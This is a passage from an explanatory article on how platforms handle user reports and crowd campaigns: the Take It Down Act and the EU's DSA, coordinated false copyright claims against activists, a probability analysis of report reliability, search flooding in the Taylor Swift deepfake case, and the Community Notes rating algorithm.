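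The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer-protection agency, enforces these duties and can seek penalties of up to $53,088 per violation. If each ignored request counts as one violation, ignoring 25 valid requests could cost a platform about $1.3 million. In its guidance for companies, the FTC also recommends steps that would help victims but aren't in the Act. It advises platforms to give each request a tracking number, to tell the requester whether they removed the image and, if not, why, and to consider using hashes to stop the image from being uploaded again.

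The Act does not settle how closely a platform may examine a request before removing the image. The law firm ZwillGen says that what triggers the duty to remove is perhaps the most significant question the Act leaves open. A cautious company has good reason to remove first, because it risks a penalty for wrongly leaving an image up, while the Act protects it from claims over images it removes in good faith. Riana Pfefferkorn, a policy fellow at Stanford, told Indicator that this creates a "shoot first, ask questions never" approach. She worries about consensual images posted by sex workers, among other things. People might also exploit the rule, which is part of the wider problem of false reports.

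### Enforcement since May 2026

On 11 May 2026 the FTC wrote to at least 15 large technology companies to remind them of the deadline, according to Orrick. On 19 May the FTC (2026) began enforcing the Act and opened a website where people can complain about platforms that ignore valid requests or have no removal process. The next day it sent warning letters to 12 companies that offer "nudify" tools. The FTC (2026) told each company that it appeared to lack a removal process and asked it to get in touch within 48 hours, but added that this was not a formal finding. The Act doesn't forbid these companies from generating such images, so a company could comply with this part of the law by adding a working removal process and still make them.

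In September the FTC was still asking the public for complaints in *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026). It doesn't appear to have announced a lawsuit under the Act or published the number of complaints. This could mean that platforms mostly comply, that investigations are still under way or that the agency isn't enforcing the Act vigorously. Pfefferkorn predicted in May that platforms close to the Trump administration, X in particular, might face few consequences even if they didn't comply.

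Data from the platforms could help settle this, but the Act doesn't oblige them to publish any. On the day the deadline passed, Techdirt called on them to report how their removal processes were working. A useful report would give the number of requests, the share that led to removal, the time each took and the number of images later restored. Without those figures, the best public evidence of compliance is Indicator's survey of forms. But having a form doesn't guarantee removal, and victims may struggle to find it. Indicator cites a review by Rachel Keels, a Cornell Tech student, who found that advertisements for paid services can push the official forms down the search results.

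### Whether a stranger may file

The Take It Down Act reserves removal requests for the person in the image or "an authorized person acting on behalf of" that person. The Congressional Research Service's *The TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2025) likewise describes removal at the depicted individual's request. One signed request from that person triggers the 48-hour deadline for removal. Fans without permission can still use the ordinary report button, but their reports don't trigger the deadline, however many they file.

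The FTC similarly says that a person may complain to the government about a platform if they or their child appear in the image, or if someone in it has given them permission. Strangers without permission therefore cannot trigger the duty to remove an image or complain to the FTC when a platform ignores a valid request.

The restriction has a good reason, because only the person shown knows for certain whether she consented. But it leaves her to find out about the image, and Qiwei objects that survivors still have to search for it, report it and start again when it turns up on another site. Supporters can search for her and pass on the links, or file the requests themselves if she authorises them. The Act doesn't set out what proof of permission a platform may demand, which could slow down a group that acts for many people. A celebrity's staff can authorise a lawyer in an afternoon, but other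 women may not know that the images exist, and until they do they can't authorise anyone.

### Notices under EU law

In the EU, Article 16 of the DSA requires hosting companies to accept notices from any person or organisation about content they consider illegal. The sender must explain why the content is illegal, give its exact web address, state that the notice is made in good faith and, except in cases of child sexual abuse, provide a name and email address. The company must confirm receipt, decide in a timely and careful way, and tell the sender the result.

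These notices get their force from liability rules. A hosting company isn't liable for illegal content it doesn't know about. A notice counts as knowledge if a careful company could see from it, without detailed legal analysis, that the content is illegal. The company must then act quickly or risk losing its protection. One clear notice is enough, and further copies have no additional legal effect.

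Fans of a singer could therefore report fake nudes of her to a platform in Europe without asking her first, and they could reasonably say that she never agreed to the images. A stranger who reports a picture of an unknown woman can be less sure of that. Anyone filing a report also needs some idea of the law, and Trujillo and colleagues cite research on the burden this places on users without legal training. The DSA doesn't itself define which content is illegal. A 2024 directive requires every member state except Denmark to criminalise sharing sexual deepfakes without consent where this is likely to cause serious harm. Those states have until June 2027 to comply.

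| Type of report | Who may file | Time limit for the platform | Who can act if the platform ignores it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Report under the platform's own rules | Any user | Usually none | Usually nobody outside the EU |
| US copyright notice | Copyright owner or their agent | Prompt removal | Copyright owner, by suing |
| Take It Down Act request | Person shown, or someone they authorise | 48 hours | FTC |
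| DSA notice | Anyone | Timely decision, with no fixed number of hours | National regulators and the European Commission |
| DSA trusted flagger's notice | Accredited organisation | Priority and no undue delay, with no fixed number of hours | National regulators and the European Commission |

Many platforms have separate forms for reporting illegal content and reporting violations of their own rules, and a user who picks the second may never send a legal notice. In October 2025 the European Commission reached a preliminary finding that Facebook and Instagram had made illegal content needlessly hard to report, with extra steps and confusing design. Mass reporting is much less effective if most users abandon the form or choose the option with less legal weight.

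### Trusted flaggers

Trusted flaggers' notices get priority under the DSA, but platforms still decide whether to remove the content. National regulators can accredit an organisation as a trusted flagger if it has expertise in a type of illegal content, is independent of the platforms and reports accurately. They can withdraw the status if the organisation's notices are often wrong.

Only organisations can hold trusted flagger status, and a fan club would have to show legal expertise and objectivity about attacks on the person it supports. A crowd can pass what it finds to a trusted flagger that covers the right kind of content, but there are few of these bodies and they have little spare capacity. Sekwenz, Beadle and Parkin (2026), in *There is literally zero funding*, counted 46 in the EU when they began recruiting interviewees in October 2025, and regulators had accredited ten more by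 the time the study was written up.

Researchers interviewed representatives of seven flagger organisations, working in fields from consumer protection to online safety. One organisation had spent six or seven months and more than 200 hours of staff time getting accredited. Workloads had grown since then but resources hadn't, and the platforms' priorities often differed from those of the flaggers. Struggling organisations may have been more willing to talk, and the researchers did not interview the platforms or regulators.

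The official figures also do not show how much this priority achieves. Trujillo and colleagues found that some platforms used different reporting procedures for their summary reports and for the EU database, so the information in the two did not match. These inconsistencies make it hard for outsiders to work out how often a trusted flagger's notice succeeds where an ordinary user's fails.

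## False and coordinated reports

A platform usually knows little about the person behind a complaint, so someone who wants to silence a critic can fill in the same forms as a victim of abuse. In 2021 Meta removed a network in Vietnam that had falsely reported activists and other public critics of the government. Gleicher (2021) wrote in *Meta’s Adversarial Threat Report* that its members sent hundreds, and in some cases thousands, of complaints against their targets, mostly from real and duplicate accounts. Some operators also posed as their targets on fake accounts and then reported the real accounts as fake, according to an extract from Meta's full report that Hack Liberty reproduces. The Vietnamese government replied that the removed accounts belonged to "anti-state" elements, according to Radio Free Asia's *Facebook removes accounts targeting critics of Vietnam’s government*.

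The following year Meta (2022) removed a network in Russia that had repeatedly reported people there and in Ukraine for invented violations. Gleicher doesn't say how many of the Vietnamese complaints succeeded, so his figures measure only the network's effort.

### A handful of copyright claims

The best-documented cases from 2025 and 2026 involve far fewer complaints. Attackers have found that a few false copyright claims can get a whole page removed. This is consistent with the Michigan test, in which X removed every picture reported for copyright infringement and none of those reported as non-consensual nudity.

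In Bangladesh, volunteers run Facebook pages that preserve videos of the July 2024 uprising, some of which prosecutors are using as evidence in trials for crimes against humanity. Global Voices' *Meta removes Bangladeshi community archivists’ pages through false copyright claims* (2026) reports that one group, The Red July, received eight to ten copyright strikes at once and lost two pages, with about 300,000 and 125,000 followers. Another archive lost its main page, with 547,000 followers, in February 2026. Its co-founder said an account had first sent messages demanding the removal of particular posts. Within two days, about seven posts received false copyright claims, and Meta removed the posts and then suspended the page. Several groups boasted online about such takedowns and posted screenshots as proof.

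Identical trademark claims from a single email address were enough for Facebook to take down five Philippine accounts in December 2025, including that of the news site Rappler, according to EU SEE's *Five Facebook accounts of Philippine media organizations, fact-checkers, commentators simultaneously taken down*.

Some people file complaints for money. OCCRP's *‘I terminated this channel’* (2026) describes how a reporter from the Georgian news outlet Monitori posed as a customer and wrote to a man whose complaint had helped get Monitori's YouTube channel removed. He said he charged between $3,000 and $5,000 for such work. When she revealed who she was, he offered to withdraw his complaints for $380 a video. YouTube later restored the channel.

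Political parties can also file copyright claims under their own names. The Reporters' Collective found that the ruling party in the Indian state of Punjab had filed claims against at least 48 posts critical of the state government since October 2025. Between January and April 2026, Facebook removed four journalists' pages after such claims. The party may own some of the footage, in which case the dispute is about whether journalists are allowed to use it.

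It is often hard to tell who organised a campaign, or even what kind of attack it was. In August 2026 the campaign group Repro Uncensored said it had confirmed dozens of removals and restrictions of accounts linked to protests in Albania against a luxury coastal development. Most appeared to involve coordinated copyright reports, and one person who filed them admitted to being paid $1,800 in cryptocurrency, according to Repro Uncensored's *Coordinated Digital Attacks Target Activists Documenting Albania’s Flamingo Revolution*. Meta restored some accounts and admitted it had removed them by mistake. The prime minister, Edi Rama, denied that the government was involved, the news site Babel reported. Press-freedom groups sided with the activists but warned, in SafeJournalists Network's *Social media platforms must protect media and public-interest accounts from coordinated manipulation*, that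 nobody had verified who was responsible or shown that the same method was used against all the accounts.

Attackers may be able to get an account suspended without reporting it. ECPMF's *Coordinated bot attacks on Instagram accounts of independent media* (2026) lists at least 12 attacks on Serbian news outlets between 8 and 30 January. The Serbian digital rights group SHARE Foundation said that many of the suspended accounts had suddenly gained large numbers of fake followers, though some had not. Instagram's automated checks may have wrongly flagged the victims for buying followers.

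Researchers will tend to find cases involving copyright claims and miss those involving ordinary reports. A copyright complaint usually gives its target a name and an email address, which journalists can investigate, but someone who loses an account to ordinary reports may never learn that there were any. These copyright cases therefore don't prove that copyright claims have replaced mass reporting.

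People who spread AI-generated fakes can also file false copyright claims to try to remove the reports that expose them. The editor of The Dissent, a Bangladeshi fact-checking site, told Global Voices that Facebook had removed several of the site's reports, including fact-checks of AI-generated images, after false copyright claims.

### What a report proves

A calculation shows why the number of reports can mislead a platform. Suppose 1% of posts are abusive, and an honest user reports an abusive post with probability 0.2 and a harmless one with probability 0.002. Of 100,000 posts, she would report 200 of the 1,000 abusive ones and 198 of the 99,000 harmless ones, so a post she reports has about a 50% chance of being abusive. If a second honest user independently judges the same 398 posts, he will report, on average, 40 of the abusive ones and 0.4 of the harmless ones, so a post they both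 report has about a 99% chance of being abusive.

Each report multiplies the odds that a post is abusive by the probability that its sender would report an abusive post, divided by the probability that they would report a harmless one. For an honest user in this example, this ratio is 0.2 / 0.002, or 100. The odds start at 1 to 99, rise to 100 to 99 after one report, and reach 10,000 to 99 after two.

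Now suppose ten people report whatever their organiser tells them to, and the organiser picks posts without caring whether they are abusive. Each person is as likely to report a harmless post as an abusive one, so their reports don't change the odds of abuse, and the probability is still 1% after all ten. If the organiser deliberately targets critics who have broken no rules, the probability is below 1%.

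Copied reports add no evidence either, even in a well-intentioned campaign. If ten friends report a fake nude because one honest user told them about it, without looking at it themselves, the probability that the reports are correct stays at about 50%.

People who see a post and don't report it also provide evidence. Each honest viewer who doesn't report it multiplies the odds of abuse by 0.8 / 0.998, or about 0.8. If one person reports a post and twenty others see it and do nothing, the probability of abuse falls from 50% back to about 1.2%. Popular posts also collect mistaken reports. At the rates in this example, a harmless video watched by a million honest people would get about 2,000 reports, so a platform that removed everything with more than 1,000 would delete it even if nobody had coordinated the reports. Outsiders don't know the real reporting rates, which are probably much lower,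 but a fixed threshold has the same flaw at any rate.

### Learning whom to believe

The calculation suggests that platforms should give more weight to people whose past reports were accurate. Tschiatschek, Singla and colleagues (2017), in *Fake News Detection in Social Networks via Crowd Signals*, published an algorithm called Detective that does this for false news. It assumes that a platform has a few experts who can establish the truth about a small number of items each day. Each day it works as follows:

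1. News items spread through the network, and some of the users who see them flag them as fake.
2. For each user, the algorithm looks up how often they flagged or ignored items that experts later judged to be fake or genuine. From these counts it works out a range of plausible values for the user's accuracy, which is wide for a newcomer and narrow for someone with a long record.
3. It draws a value at random from each user's range, with likelier values coming up more often.
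4. Treating these values as correct, it combines the flags and the silences on each item into a probability that the item is fake, much as in the example above.
5. It multiplies that probability by the number of people who would still see the item if it stayed up, and sends the items with the highest results to the experts.
6. The platform removes the items that the experts judge to be fake, and the algorithm adds all their verdicts to the users' records.

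The random draw in the third step helps the platform learn how accurate unknown users are. Suppose the platform knows that one user is slightly better than chance, while another is either always right or always wrong. An algorithm that uses only its best guess will treat the second user's reports as worthless, always follow the first user, and never learn which kind the second user is. Tschiatschek and colleagues proved that in such cases the total loss of any algorithm of this kind, compared with one that knows everyone's true accuracy, grows at a steady rate. Detective's total loss grows only about as fast as the square root of the number of days, so its average daily loss shrinks towards zero, though this could take a very long time on a large network.

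The researchers tested Detective in a simulation that used real friendships among 4,039 Facebook users but invented everything else, including the news and the users' behaviour. About a fifth of the news was fake, and experts could check five items in each of 100 rounds. Good users judged items correctly 90% of the time, spammers 10% and indifferent users 50%. Detective prevented nearly as much exposure to fake news as a hypothetical system given the correct label for every item. In a further test with only good users and spammers, Detective still worked when most users were spammers, while a version that gave all users equal weight got worse as the share of spammers grew.

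This result is only partly reassuring, because the simulated spammers were easy to handle. If someone is wrong nine times out of ten, the algorithm can learn to believe the opposite of what they report, which makes them as useful as someone who is right that often. The spammers also made their mistakes independently, whereas people in a real campaign agree on a target. The simulation didn't include attackers who could report obvious spam accurately for months to build up a good record, then falsely report one journalist.

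Even without attackers, users with a good record of accurate reporting may be rare. Tschiatschek and colleagues cite a study of LinkedIn data by David Freeman, who found that only a small number of users were good at spotting fake accounts and stayed accurate over time.

Weighting reports by the reporter's record also does little for victims. A woman who reports a fake nude of herself may never have reported anything before. Detective would give her the same starting weight as any other newcomer, although she is the best witness. A platform that relies on records therefore needs a separate route for people who say they are the person shown, though attackers can make false claims there too.

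### Other defences and their costs

A platform can count reports that arrive together as one. This would have reduced the effect of the Vietnamese network's reports, but also of those from Taylor Swift's fans, who reported real abuse in a sudden rush. Timing alone can't distinguish the two. It would be better to check whether the same accounts have often reported the same targets before, or whether someone announced the attack in advance, as some of the Bangladeshi groups did. To find such announcements, the company has to look outside its own reporting system.

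A platform can also limit or ban people who repeatedly file false reports, but identifying them is difficult. When the Bangladeshi archivists contacted people whose names appeared on the complaints, those people said they had filed nothing. Banning them would have punished the wrong people, and the real complainants could have opened new email accounts.

Human review before removal prevents many errors. In the example above, a platform that automatically removed every post the honest user reported would delete 198 harmless posts along with 200 abusive ones. But review takes time, and if the platform hides the post in the meantime, a false report still keeps it out of view for a few hours or days. That may be long enough for the attacker's purposes just before a protest or an election. Hiding posts before review therefore makes more sense for sexual images than for political videos.

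### Legal protection against false claims

Under American copyright law, an uploader can contest a false claim by sending a counter-notice, and the platform then restores the material after 10 to 14 business days unless the claimant goes to court. Anyone who knowingly files a false notice or counter-notice may have to pay damages, as the law firm Reed Smith explains.

These rules work best between companies that can find each other, and neither would have helped the Bangladeshi archivists much. Two to three weeks is a long time for a page that covers current events. The uploader must also put a name, address and telephone number on the counter-notice, and the platform passes a copy to the complainant, which is dangerous for activists who have already received threats. It is also hard to sue for damages when the complainant used a false name and a disposable email address.

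In the EU, the Digital Services Act requires online platforms, except small ones, to temporarily stop processing notices from anyone who frequently submits manifestly unfounded notices. The platform must first warn them and consider the number of bad notices, their share of the total and how serious the misuse is. This could stop one person who files a hundred false notices, but it is much less useful against a group whose members file one each, because none of them does it frequently. The Act also gives every author the right to receive reasons for a decision and appeal it, which may help more against such a group.

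News organisations have some extra protection. SafeJournalists Network points to the European Media Freedom Act, which requires the largest platforms to give qualifying media their reasons before restricting them, let them respond and prioritise their complaints. Volunteer archivists and individual activists may not qualify, and Albania and Serbia are outside the EU.

The Take It Down Act, which gives platforms 48 hours to remove an intimate image after a valid request, has weaker safeguards against false requests than American copyright law. According to the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2025), platforms don't have to check whether a claim is true or who made it. The Act has no counter-notice procedure and no penalty for knowingly false requests.

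Critics argue that this endangers lawful speech. The digital rights group EFF says that 48 hours is too short to verify claims, especially for small companies, and that the automated filters companies will use to find copies often catch news reporting and commentary. In a letter to the Senate, EFF and other groups, including the Authors Guild and the Freedom of the Press Foundation, warned that the removal rules cover far more than the definitions elsewhere in the law. For instance, the removal rules lack the criminal part's exception for matters of public concern. A hurried company might also remove a picture that the Act doesn't cover.

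The main argument against a counter-notice procedure is that abusers could use it against their victims. A man who had posted a fake nude of his former partner could demand that the platform restore it, and she would have to sue him within about two weeks to keep it offline. The Regulatory Review's *The Promise and Limits of the TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026) suggests that lawmakers may have left the procedure out deliberately to spare victims further harm, but also predicts that people will exploit its absence. Leaving a fake nude up by mistake is also harder to undo than removing a lawful picture, because a platform can restore the picture but can't make people forget a nude they have already seen.

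That is a good reason not to copy the copyright procedure, but it doesn't justify having no appeal. Platforms could hide the image while an independent reviewer considers the uploader's objection, without telling the uploader who complained. A penalty for deliberately false reports is harder to design, because an abuser could threaten a woman with it even if her report was true.

Someone could also try to get a genuine image removed by calling it a deepfake. This lie would gain little under the Take It Down Act, which covers both real and AI-made intimate images, so lying about consent would work better. The deepfake claim is more useful under a platform's own rules on synthetic media, where a politician's supporters might report authentic footage as AI-made. Some would sincerely believe the footage was fake, as many users did with real footage from Gaza. Outsiders can't count such reports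 because platforms don't publish them.

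## Filling search results with harmless posts

Search flooding doesn't depend on a platform's reviewers, and a victim's supporters can start it without knowing the platform's rules or getting her permission. How far the abusive posts fall in search results depends on how the platform ranks posts.

### How a flood changes what a searcher sees

X offers several views of its search results. "Latest" lists matching posts with the newest first, after filtering out spam accounts and a few other kinds. "Top" ranks them. According to X's *Search Recommendations*, the system collects about 500 candidate posts, scores each one and shows the best 50. The score is

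engagement + 0.5 × health + 0.031 × relevance

A like, reply, repost or quote counts fully towards engagement, a click on the photo counts half and a long look counts a tenth. Spam reports, blocks and rule violations affect the health score. Relevance depends mainly on how well the post matches the search. X doesn't publish the scale of each score, so relevance may still matter a lot despite its small multiplier. The company may also have used a different formula in January 2024, when Taylor Swift's fans flooded the site.

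Suppose 1,000 posts match a search, 50 of them abusive and 950 harmless, and a page shows 20. If every post has an equal chance of appearing, the page contains one abusive post on average. Without the harmless posts, all 20 would be abusive. But suppose each abusive post carries 50 times the ranking weight of a harmless one because many people have liked and shared it. The abusive posts then have a total weight of 2,500 against 950, so they take about 72% of the places, or roughly 14 out of 20. To get back to an average of one abusive post per page, supporters would need 47,500 harmless posts.

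Adding harmless posts can work even less well in real search rankings, which sort posts by score instead of choosing them at random. If every abusive post outscores every harmless one, the abusive posts fill the page however many harmless ones supporters add. Supporters would then do better to like and repost a few harmless posts until those rise to the top. Reporting may also help, because spam reports lower a post's health score even if X never removes the post.

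In "Latest", the mix of posts depends only on how fast users post each kind. If they publish five abusive and 95 harmless posts a minute, a page of 20 again shows one abusive post on average, but the effect fades when supporters stop posting for the night.

X also lists currently popular topics, called trends, and clicking on one opens its search results. X's *Trends Recommendations* explains that the company filters out new accounts with few followers when it looks for trends. Organised volunteers can still create trends. In *Effects of Algorithmic Trend Promotion*, Schlessinger, Garimella and colleagues studied 75 hashtags that volunteers for India's ruling party promoted in 2019 by posting prepared tweets at an agreed time. On the day of the campaign, 62 of them trended across the country.

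Flooding search results has little effect on people who don't search. They may still see the abuse because someone they follow reposted it or a friend sent them a link.

### The Taylor Swift images

In The Philadelphia Inquirer's *X has paused some Taylor Swift searches as deepfake explicit images*, Ben Decker, founder of the threat intelligence group Memetica, says the Taylor Swift images came from a campaign that had been producing sexual fakes of famous women on fringe sites since 2023, and that one of the images was online by 6 January 2024. Platformer's *The Taylor Swift deepfakes are a warning* cites 404 Media's reporting that the images had appeared in a Telegram group a day before they went viral on X. The group's members used at least one free Microsoft image generator.

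On Wednesday 24 January the images spread widely on X. "Taylor Swift AI" became a trending topic in some regions, and searching for the phrase brought up the images, according to Popular Science's *AI-generated Taylor Swift porn deepfakes ran rampant on X*. Fans responded by posting flattering pictures of Swift with the hashtag #ProtectTaylorSwift, and some said they were also reporting accounts that shared the fakes. On Thursday, X said it was removing every image it had identified. One of the most viewed posts came down that day, and X suspended the account behind it.

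News organisations reported different view counts. The Star's *Outrage over deepfake porn images of Taylor Swift* (2024) gave 47 million views for one image online for around 17 hours. The Verge, in a passage quoted by Platformer, gave more than 45 million views and 24,000 reposts for one post over the same length of time. These are probably two counts of the same post. The Independent's *‘Disgusting’ explicit Taylor Swift AI images circulated on X/Twitter despite platform rules* cited other US reports of more than 27 million views in 19 hours. That can't be the final count for the same post, because it has fewer views over a longer time. It may refer to other posts, or a reporter may have noted the count before X removed the post. None of these figures is a number of people, because one person can view a post several times.

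Copies stayed up on other accounts, and new fakes appeared. By Sunday 28 January X was blocking searches for the singer's name. On Monday, searching for her name returned an error message, but putting it in quotation marks brought up some posts. KERO's *X restores searches for Swift after fake nudes prompted temporary halt* says the explicit images weren't among them. X lifted the block on Monday evening, according to South China Morning Post's *X lifts ban on Taylor Swift searches*.

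While it lasted, the block hid the fans' posts along with the fakes. It also prompted viral posts claiming that Elon Musk, X's owner, was hiding Swift because she had supported Joe Biden. Snopes found that claim false.

### Whether the fans made the difference

New America's *Utilizing the Online Crowd* (2024) says the fans' posts "essentially drowned the images out", but does not measure this effect. Saner (2024), in *Can Anything Stop The Deepfakes?*, gives fans most of the credit for mobilising and reporting the images. Fans did post in large numbers, and some said they had filed reports, but nobody outside X knows how many reports arrived or whether they caused the removal.

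The most viewed post already had tens of millions of views when X removed it. Press coverage and the singer's fame could also explain why X acted. The White House expressed alarm on Friday, too late to explain Thursday's removal but perhaps early enough to influence X's decision to block searches. Snopes reports that X blocked searches because the images kept spreading despite its removals, which suggests that the flood of harmless posts hadn't contained them either. The images might have spread further without the flood.

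To measure the effect, researchers would need copies of the search results from before, during and after the flood, and the number of views that came from search. No such study of the Swift case seems to exist. *Adapting Social Spam Infrastructure for Political Censorship*, by Thomas, Grier and Paxson, contains the best measurement of any flood. It uses data on the results that Twitter (now X) showed to searchers after Russia's disputed election in December 2011. An unknown attacker used 25,860 fake accounts to post 440,793 tweets under 20 hashtags in two days, about a third of the tweets the researchers collected under those hashtags.

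People who used the default search, which ranked tweets by relevance, saw 53% fewer of the attacker's tweets than people who used the real-time list. Among the five most recent tweets in each set of ranked results, the reduction was 64%. Ranking might weaken a flood from fans less than it weakened this one from fake accounts, because fans have real followers who like and share their posts, but the study didn't test this.

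### Taking over a hashtag

In June 2020, during the protests over the police killing of George Floyd, fans of Korean pop music (K-pop) used flooding against racists. DW's *K-pop fans take over #WhiteLivesMatter hashtag* (2020) describes how they filled the hashtag with pictures and videos of their favourite singers. Many people flooded the phrase "Whiteout Wednesday" in a similar way, some with pictures of correction fluid. A Global News reporter had the impression that these posts had largely drowned out the far-right users promoting the phrase.

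Evidence is firmer that opponents can change what a hashtag contains. *Divergent discourse between protests and counter-protests* (Gallagher, Reagan and colleagues, 2016) analysed more than 860,000 tweets and found that supporters of Black Lives Matter accounted for a significant portion of the use of #AllLivesMatter, a hashtag created in opposition to their movement. Many used it to argue with the slogan directly. The analysis does not show what people saw when they searched for the hashtag.

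A racist hashtag is an easier target for flooding than a victim's name, because the people doing it lose nothing if the hashtag becomes useless. But Good Morning America reported that some users at first thought the K-pop fans flooding #WhiteLivesMatter were using it sincerely.

### Floods that bury news

The same method can hide information that people urgently need. On 24 November 2022 an apartment fire in Urumqi, in western China, killed ten people, and protests against the government's COVID-19 restrictions followed in several cities. People who searched Twitter for those cities' Chinese names found mostly advertisements for escorts, pornography and gambling. An analyst quoted by SFist (2022) said over 95% of the results were spam.

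Many observers blamed the Chinese government. Alex Stamos, then director of the Stanford Internet Observatory, initially said the evidence pointed to an intentional attack, ABC 17 News reported. But in Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Content Moderation Survivor Bias*, his colleague David Thiel searched for tweets naming 39 Chinese cities and found that this kind of spam was common before the fire. Twitter took days to delete spam, so the most recent days always looked worst. When Thiel repeated the search on 8 December, the peak of about 70,000 tweets on 28 November had shrunk by almost half. He agreed that the spam had drowned out posts about the protests but found no evidence that anyone had intended this.

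People still disagree about whether the spam is commercial or run by Beijing. DFRLab's *Spambots continue to suppress speech and enable harassment of the Chinese community* (2024) also concluded that the spammers were probably trying to sell something. It found them still active in May 2024, when Chinese speakers searching for news of an alleged Chinese spy in Australia mostly found spam. In January 2026 X's head of product, Nikita Bier, accused Beijing of flooding search results with pornography during unrest and said it controlled 5 to 10 million accounts. The Strategist's *Too casually, X tells us how Beijing is spamming Chinese users* (2026) points out that X has published no evidence for this.

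Attackers can also use a flood to push a hashtag off the trending list. First Draft's *Sockpuppets and spambots* describes how thousands of accounts posted nonsense under Mexican protest hashtags, which triggered Twitter's anti-spam measures and stopped the hashtags from trending. K-pop posts can also get in the way of a cause. *Using Network Analysis on Twitter Data to Identify Threats* (2021) found them among the unrelated material under Indonesian activists' hashtags.

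### What cheap AI-generated posts change

Nobody seems to have measured a flood of AI-written posts, but the way platforms filter spam suggests that AI could make one harder to filter. Twitter's spam rules in 2011 targeted duplicate content, among other things, and the Chinese spambots of 2024 were recognisable partly because they reused pictures with only slight changes. AI can give every post different words and a different picture, which removes that clue. Fans could use it to stop filters from treating their posts as copies. If they generate flattering pictures of the victim, though, they too are using her likeness without permission.

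Real followers are harder to produce than text, which should help fans in "Top" results, though attackers can imitate followers to some extent. The Russian bots of 2011 mostly followed one another, perhaps to make their tweets rank higher. DFRLab found accounts on sale for less than 50 cents each. In "Latest" results, where volume counts most, a small group with bought accounts and a text generator could compete with a large crowd.

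When posts take little effort to make, abusers probably benefit more than supporters. Even if all posts rank equally, supporters need 19 harmless posts for each abusive one to keep the abuse to one in 20 posts. If an abuser can automatically publish 1,000 fakes an hour, supporters need to publish 19,000.

### Side effects for victims

Flooding search results can draw attention to the abuse it is meant to hide. To bury the results for "Taylor Swift AI", fans would have had to use that phrase, which might have helped it trend. A separate hashtag such as #ProtectTaylorSwift avoids this, but a post with only that hashtag may not appear in the search that brings up the fakes. Angry replies can also draw attention to the abuse, because X's description of its ranking does not distinguish hostile replies from friendly ones.

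In a study of hashtags from India and Turkey, Schlessinger and colleagues estimated that trending increased new tweets by 60% to 130% within five minutes. This was only about one extra tweet a minute, but the extra tweets came from people whose contacts hadn't used the hashtag. The researchers couldn't count people who looked without posting, who are the main concern when the images are sexual.

Supporters can bury useful posts too. In June 2020, many people posted black squares on Instagram with #BlackoutTuesday to support the racial justice protests. Some added #BlackLivesMatter, which pushed down news and practical advice for protesters under that hashtag. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2020) later cited #BlackoutTuesday as an example of an unsuccessful campaign. If a woman posts a statement about fakes of herself and asks witnesses to come forward, a thousand kind messages under her name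 could hide it.

Most victims couldn't organise a flood. A student with 20 willing friends would need each of them to write about 48 harmless posts to reach the 950 in the example, and few people would like or share them. New America, though enthusiastic about the Swift campaign, accepts that victims can't generally expect this kind of help. Flooding also doesn't work when classmates share a fake nude in a private group chat, because the chat has no public search page.

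## How Community Notes decides which notes appear

Unlike search flooding, Community Notes puts a correction under the fake itself, so X needs a way to choose among the corrections that users propose. The programme began in January 2021 as a pilot called Birdwatch. By December 2025, about 1.3 million people had given some 184 million ratings to more than 2.2 million notes, according to *Hyperactive Minority Alter the Stability of Community Notes* (Nudo, Nemmi and colleagues, 2026).

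### From a request to a status

A user who suspects that a video of a senator taking a bribe was made with AI can request a note from the post's menu if she has a verified phone number. X's *Request a Note* says that users in the feature's pilot could make five requests a day at first, and that this limit could rise or fall depending on whether their requests led to helpful notes. The programme's most successful writers were alerted once a post had at least five requests and at least one for every 25,000 views, so a video with a million views needed 40. The alert lasted 24 hours.

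Most requests for a note don't result in one that everyone can see. Bouchaud and Ramaciotti (2025) analysed X's public data up to March 2025 in *Community Notes undermoderate polarizing content by design creating risks in electoral processes*. Nearly four in five posts with a request had only one. Even among posts with requests from five or more people, just 17% got a note that was visible to everyone.

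Contributors can also write notes that nobody has requested. To join, a person needs an account at least six months old, a verified phone number and no recent rule violations. Newcomers can only rate notes. In *From Birdwatch to Community Notes, from Twitter to X*, Mohammadi, Chinichian and colleagues (2025) explain that newcomers earn the right to write notes when their score reaches five, and that the score rises when their rating matches a note's final status and falls when it doesn't.

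The note's writer explains what is wrong with the post, nearly always with a link to a source. Some contributors instead write notes arguing that the post needs no correction, but X doesn't display these notes. Other contributors see the proposed note under the post and rate it helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. They can also tick reasons for their rating, such as poor sources.

Every note starts with the status "needs more ratings" and is visible only to contributors. If the algorithm finds enough agreement that the note is helpful, the status changes to "helpful" and X shows the note to everyone. If it finds enough agreement that the note is unhelpful, the status changes to "not helpful". The status can change again as more ratings arrive. Miller, Baxter and colleagues (2026), members of X's Community Notes team, report in *Community-Driven API and AI Writer Design for Openly Scaling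 Community Notes* that in practice a note needs about ten ratings to become "helpful" and about five to become "not helpful".

Of the notes in Bouchaud and Ramaciotti's data that called a post misleading, 12% were rated helpful, 3% were rated not helpful and 85% stayed undecided. Undecided notes are labeled "Needs more ratings", which describes many of them poorly. When Miller and colleagues looked at undecided notes in June 2026, 46% already had ten or more ratings. Raters didn't agree on those notes, so more ratings of the same kind wouldn't have helped.

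### The trouble with counting votes

Birdwatch originally selected a note if at least 84% of its ratings were helpful. But raters tend to favour notes that suit their politics, so a large or well-organised group could get its own notes displayed. If 90 of the senator's opponents rated a note about the video helpful and 10 supporters rated it unhelpful, the note would appear with 90% approval, even though everyone voted along party lines.

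Wojcik, Hilgard and colleagues at Twitter described the replacement algorithm in *Birdwatch* (2022). It estimates how much of a note's approval comes from raters who share the note's viewpoint, and shows the note only if the remaining approval is high enough.

### The formula

The algorithm counts a helpful rating as 1, a somewhat helpful one as 0.5 and an unhelpful one as 0. For each rater *u* and note *n*, it predicts the rating like this:

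predicted rating = μ + i_u + i_n + f_u · f_n

- μ is the overall average, or how readily raters in general call notes helpful.
- i_u is the rater's generosity. Some people approve of nearly everything, so their approval means less.
- i_n is the note's broad appeal, the approval that neither generous raters nor shared viewpoints can explain.
- f_u · f_n is the match between the rater's viewpoint and the note's. Each viewpoint is a single number, positive or negative. If both have the same sign, the product is positive and the predicted rating goes up. If the signs differ, it goes down.

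Nobody tells the algorithm which party a rater supports, or which side a note favours. It has only a huge table of raters and notes, mostly blank because most people never rate most notes. In the first 45 weeks of Birdwatch, the average note had just ten ratings. The computer tries values for all the terms and keeps adjusting them to make this total as small as possible:

sum of (actual rating − predicted rating)² + 0.15 × (i_u² + i_n² + μ²) + 0.03 × (f_u² + f_n²)

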